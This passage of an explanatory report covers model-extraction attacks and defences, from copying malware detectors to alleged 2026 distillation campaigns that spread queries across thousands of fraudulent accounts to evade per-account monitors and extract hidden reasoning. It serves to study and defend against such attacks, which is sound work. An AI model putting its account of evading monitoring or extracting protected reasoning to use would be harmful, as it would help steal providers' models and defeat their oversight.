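queries, where a smaller δ means a smaller chance of failure. The errors therefore raise the cost of copying but don't prevent it. In their tests on linear classifiers, the cost at Amazon's prices rose from $0.09 to $3.65, or from about 900 queries to 36,500.

A service can avoid this weakness by always giving the same wrong answer to the same input, or by making more errors on some inputs than on others. Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined a defence that picks a slightly different classifier for each query, so that most errors fall near the decision boundary. It resisted attackers who searched for that boundary, but not those who trained a copy on ordinary examples. They conclude that a vendor may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent copying.

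*QUEEN* (2024) describes a way to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. If the honest score is 0.8 and the copy currently gives 0.6, training on the honest answer would raise the copy's score. The service instead returns

2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4

which lowers it. The service has to estimate what the copy would say, since it can't see the copy. In a malware detector with a threshold of 0.5, this answer would also label a malicious file clean.

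D-ADD limits the harm by altering answers only for suspicious accounts, but false alarms matter much more when the penalty is a random answer. A mislabelled photo is annoying, but a customer could lose its files if an antivirus product labels ransomware clean. A security vendor using this defence would have to exclude altered answers that let a threat through, and a copier could then trust every "clean" label.

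Stronger protection usually means worse service, so defences can be compared fairly only when they reduce usefulness to honest users by the same amount. Wang and Luan set fixed limits on lost usefulness and measure the copy's accuracy under rounding, labels without scores and several kinds of altered answers. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) proposes drawing a curve that shows how useful the answers are to an honest user and to an attacker.

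A vendor can rewrite a language model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including three of this kind. How well a defence worked depended on the attack, so a good result against one copying method is weak evidence that the defence will work against others.

### Marking the model

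A watermark is a secret pattern in a model's behaviour that helps its owner identify a copy. The owner chooses some unusual inputs, called triggers, and trains the model to give unexpected answers to them. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it the triggers and counts the matches. If unrelated models give the unexpected answer to 10 per cent of the triggers, an owner with 50 triggers would expect about 5 matches from a model that isn't a copy, and 40 matches would be almost impossible by chance.

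Each trigger in a malware detector is a deliberate mistake. If a trigger makes the detector accept a malicious file, anyone who discovers it can use it to evade the product. It would be safer to use harmless files that the detector wrongly flags as malicious, provided they are so unusual that customers are unlikely to have them.

A watermark may not survive copying. Someone who trains a copy on ordinary files might never send a trigger, so the copy would not be trained on the unexpected answers. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (2021) cites research showing that watermarks did not withstand model extraction. Hengrui Jia and others responded with "entangled watermarks", which tie the triggers to features the model also uses for its normal task, so that a copy is more likely to learn both. *Proof-of-Learning* warns that attackers may also be able to remove a watermark or make it ineffective.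 It describes dataset inference, an alternative for unmarked models in which the owner uses the original training data to test the suspected copy.

The vendor of a language model can put a statistical signal, or watermark, in the model's answers and look for it in any model trained on them. Liu and colleagues tested whether attackers could remove the watermark by paraphrasing the answers, or by translating them into French and back, before training. Weakening the watermark could also make the copy less capable and less faithful to the original, so watermarking can leave the attacker with a worse model even if it fails to identify the copy. However, a watermark that does identify the copy hasn't necessarily made copying harder.

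All of these tests require access to the copy. A vendor that suspects a competitor can buy the competitor's product and query it, though the competitor may return only labels or block the account. Watermarks may therefore help in a dispute between companies, but they offer almost no protection against an intruder who rehearses attacks on a private computer, because the vendor cannot query that copy.

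The owner also needs to test independently trained models for comparison, because two detectors trained on the same public malware could share some odd mistakes.

### Can a vendor prevent copying?

There is an argument that no defence can fully prevent copying. A useful service has to answer most queries correctly. If an attacker can send the same kinds of queries as honest customers, the service can't give the attacker bad answers without also giving them to customers. The attacker therefore receives a growing set of mostly correct examples and can train a model on them.

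*OML* (2024) proves a formal version, that no scheme of the kind it studies can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. It also gives a limit on the number of answers, N, that a vendor can safely provide:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the attacker's chance of failure and c is a constant. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, a model with a complexity of 1,000 has a limit of 100,000 answers if the attacker accepts an error of 10 per cent, and 10 million if the attacker accepts only 1 per cent. A vendor can't get a usable number from the formula, because c is unspecified and d is hard to measure for a real detector. Staying below the limit also doesn't guarantee safety.

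The argument that copying can't be completely prevented is convincing, but it leaves open how expensive copying has to be. Most security measures only raise the cost of an attack, and a vendor may be satisfied if copying costs more than the copy is worth. The final cost therefore matters more than the relative increase. Random errors made copying a linear classifier about 40 times as expensive, but the total was still only $3.65, which almost anyone could afford.

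*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making clients do computation to receive answers, with the amount adjusted to the risk. A fixed delay would do little against an attack that needs few queries. A tenth of a second per query would add less than seven minutes to the 4,000 queries that Rigaki and Garcia used to copy each antivirus product. It would add about nine days to AVHunter's 8 million scans of each product, though an attacker could spread those over several machines. Calibration is meant to put most of the delay on the queries that reveal the most, but, like monitoring, it depends on recognising those queries.

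Making a model harder to copy is more likely to deter a competitor who wants a cheap product than an intruder with a valuable target. It also works only if the attacker has no easier option. The antivirus experiments showed that a free public model can be about as useful as a copy for preparing malware, and query limits would not stop an attacker from using one.

### Products that work offline

Most of these defences assume that queries pass through the vendor's servers. A malware detector that works offline can answer millions of queries without the vendor seeing them. Juuti and colleagues suggest running the monitor on the customer's device, where it could block someone trying to copy the model, but they assume that secure hardware isolates the model. Without such protection, a customer who controls the computer could turn off the monitor or erase its record of past queries.

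The number of scans would also be a weak warning sign, because an ordinary full scan may cover several hundred thousand files, far more than some attackers need to copy an antivirus product. The vendor could limit how often the product rescans slightly altered versions of the same file, which would slow a method like AVHunter's. However, this limit would also inconvenience software developers, and it would not affect an attacker who uses many different files.

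Frequent updates may protect an offline detector better than monitoring, because they can make a copy out of date even if the vendor does not know it exists. But when antivirus products were updated over seven months, their agreement with earlier copies fell only slightly. To make an old copy less useful, the vendor may have to change how the detector judges files, not just add signatures, for example by retraining it with different features. This can introduce new false alarms, so the vendor needs to test each version before release.

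A vendor can use an old version of its detector to measure how well later updates protect against copying. A perfect copy made three months ago would behave exactly like the version shipped then. The vendor can run that version on this week's files and count how often it disagrees with the current one, especially on malware that the current one misses. If both versions miss nearly the same files, an intruder could still use an old copy to find malware that the current version misses.

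## Distillation of leading models through many accounts

Monitoring that checks each account separately can miss a company that spreads its queries across thousands of accounts. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of using many accounts in this way to copy the abilities of leading American language models. The American companies rely on automated detection to notice such copying, so the defense is often an AI security tool.

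The copying takes the form of distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers

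loss = −Σ ln g(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where g is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The loss is 2.30. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.43, and the student has become much more likely to write the same answer.

Distillation uses nearly the same formula as training a surrogate. But unlike an intruder who copies a malware detector, a developer who distils a language model wants the teacher's skills without its mistakes. The developer could ask the teacher for a thousand programs, run them all and train the student only on those that work.

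The student can learn from the teacher's grades instead of imitating its text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers who have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to raise its average grade. A student could in principle learn to solve problems that its teacher can't, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Developers can also use the teacher to write practice problems or to remove errors from other training data.

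Distillation is ordinary when the teacher model's owner agrees to it. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The dispute is about what the industry calls adversarial distillation, which OpenAI defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help build another. CNAS's definition covers only distillation for a foreign adversary, so it would exclude an American start-up that did the same thing to an American rival.

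### Why each account can look harmless

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that attackers used. The prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customers might ask for the same thing, so the prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

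The published totals show that each account needs to send relatively few prompts. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. In a later case, OpenAI found 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each. The research monitors described earlier examined between 16 and 500 queries from one account, so most of those users had sent too few matching prompts for such monitors to judge.

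A provider can instead count how many users send a certain kind of prompt across all its accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million users, and 1 in 10,000 normally sends such a prompt in a given week. The provider expects about 1,000 such users. If 5,000 appear, a campaign is almost certainly under way. But the prompts alone don't show which users make up the extra 4,000 or so, and blocking all 5,000 would cut off about 1,000 honest customers.

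Links between accounts can help a provider tell campaign accounts from honest ones. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If such links tied together 90 per cent of 4,000 campaign accounts and only 1 per cent of 1,000 honest ones, the provider would flag 3,600 campaign accounts and 10 honest ones. The real share of honest accounts flagged could be much higher, because colleagues often share a payment card and students share a university's network.

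A model provider could mistake a busy security team's traffic for a distillation attack. Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas and very repetitive structure among the hallmarks of such attacks. Traffic from an AI assistant that reads security alerts has both, since the assistant may send the same instructions with tens of thousands of alerts a day.

### What the companies and the US government allege

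In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models. It said it had "high confidence" that they were responsible, based on network addresses, request details and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check it.

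Other companies made similar complaints at about the same time. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning but did not say who was responsible. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because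 it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The advisory is specific, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 had been available since January 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have merged earlier and later campaigns, but the dates as printed are impossible. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download under a permissive licence. Anthropic and OpenAI make the general accusation from their own records, so it doesn't depend on these entries, but I would be cautious about relying on any single entry.

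OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, is the most recent of the three main reports. It describes an attempt to obtain protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working through a task. OpenAI said nobody had broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. The activity began in early July and had grown to 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation.

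OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons.

Researchers had already complained about a lack of evidence in July, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with Anthropic's technology. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some credited the model's technical innovations. The September advisory repeats the accusation and names Claude Fable 5 as the teacher model.

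### The replies from China

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said distillation is a common, neutral technique and that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it accused Washington of double standards. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

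Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and openness to cooperation. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry addressed none of the allegations against individual companies. As far as was publicly known on 10 September, neither had the companies. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's report and published no answer. This silence is weak evidence, because a company that may face sanctions has good reason to say nothing even if the accusation is false.

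The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but its reply does not address the accusation, which is about false accounts and lack of permission. Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to use, while Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

### Is it theft?

The simplest legal complaint is breach of contract. Anthropic says the accounts violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. But people often break terms of service, and few would call that theft.

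The companies may have committed a crime by using fraudulent credentials to get access. CNAS argues that this may count as wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Both offences concern how someone gained access rather than what they learned, so a company that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained a rival model on the answers would probably have committed neither.

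Trade-secret law covers what someone learned, but it is unclear how well it applies to distillation. Owners must take reasonable steps to protect a secret, and model providers give ordinary answers to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection because providers deliberately withhold it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, and distillation through false accounts seems to involve both. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) judges that neither this law nor the hacking law is likely to be enough against large, state-backed campaigns.

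Under OpenAI's terms of use, customers own the outputs they receive but break their contract if they use those outputs to build competing models. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so a provider may have no copyright in what its model writes.

Critics also point out that AI companies trained their own models on books and websites without asking the owners. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* adds "yes, you read that right" when it reports the two companies' complaint of data theft. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case.

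If a company may train on a novel because the model learns from it without replacing it, similar reasoning might seem to permit training on a model's answers. The American companies reply that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, and that the distillers accepted a contract and gave false details to get it. The second reply seems stronger to me, but it is an objection to the deception, not the training. On that view, "theft" fairly describes obtaining hidden reasoning by trickery, but not learning from answers that someone openly paid for.

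### How much a student gains

The amount of text the companies collected is easier to estimate than what they gained from it. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate good solutions using about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that the extracted volume is orders of magnitude larger, even when divided among the three companies.

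The three did not collect equal shares, however. Applying Lambert's estimate to Anthropic's count for each company gives very different amounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 122 to 325 billion |

DeepSeek's share of the exchanges is smaller than the R1 dataset, so the comparison works for MiniMax and Moonshot but not for DeepSeek. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and all three companies may have collected more from other providers.

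Measuring the gain from distillation directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the companies' models nor their data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a focus on commercially useful skills would produce that pattern.

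Epoch AI has tested some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks, according to CNAS. CNAS also argues that competitive companies would not spend so much on distillation if it did not work. This is weak evidence at best, since competing companies often try many things at once without knowing which work.

Experiments have produced different results on how much the hidden reasoning matters. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises tests in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those trained only on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for solving them.

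Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that the advantage of training on full hidden reasoning can disappear. With further reinforcement learning, student models improved just as much from data that is easy to get from current services. The two results may differ because of the amount of reinforcement learning, and a serious competitor would presumably do plenty of it.

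Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student model trained on a teacher model's programs learns to program and sees few of the teacher's refusals. But Anthropic reports no test of this in its post, and the student's developer can add its own safeguards.

### Checking identities and sharing warnings

Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI banned the accounts it identified, improved its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. Stricter checks delay honest students and researchers, and a banned customer can often return under another name.

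Anthropic has built classifiers for distillation patterns and tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price.

These measures work only on activity the provider can see. A customer can use Claude through Amazon's cloud instead of Anthropic's own service, and Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Other services forward requests to several developers' models. Each company may therefore see only a small, unremarkable part of a large campaign.

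Sharing warnings would help. Anthropic says it already gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies could compare hashes to find out whether they had received the same prompt, without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single word changes, so the system would need a way to match prompts that are similar but not identical.

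The law also slows information sharing between AI companies. Companies worry that competition law might forbid it, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS recommends official guidance that would allow companies to share account details and patterns of behaviour, but not the contents of prompts. Rep. George Whitesides' office has announced a bipartisan bill, introduced with Rep. Latta and Sens. Schiff and Banks, to allow more sharing.

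### Hiding the reasoning and altering answers

Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning from users, and some show a summary instead. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held in practice, a million attempts would yield about 540,000 pieces of reasoning from GPT-6 Astra and about 2,000 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

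That hides the reasoning much better, but the test did not measure how much a student model could learn from what remains visible. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for someone to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. They suggest that defences that analyse many requests together may be more effective.

Hiding the reasoning also hurts customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an AI agent is going astray. If a security team's assistant disconnected the wrong server, for example, the team could not read its reasoning to find out why.

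The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. As with altered answers from a malware detector, false alarms would harm honest customers, who might not notice that their answers had got slightly worse. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without worsening the service for legitimate customers, but it has not shown how well they work.

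### Government action

The White House first responded on 23 April 2026 with a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, the White House promised to share information with American AI companies, to help them coordinate, and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would worry China's AI companies.

The day before, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43 to 0. The bill would order an assessment of foreign extraction attacks and create a public list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The Center for Data Innovation supports the idea but says the bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on terms-of-service violations. A company could widen the definition by rewriting its terms.

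The bill has not become law. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, lists votes in the full House and the Senate as pending. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. A listing might not stop distillation anyway. CNAS explains that US export rules do not currently control access to a model over the internet, so an American provider might still be allowed to answer a listed company's requests.

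In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule that restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power in overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that this rule and American companies' defences against distillation are together delaying new models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from each. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast concerns access to chips and does not depend on whether distillation accounts are blocked.
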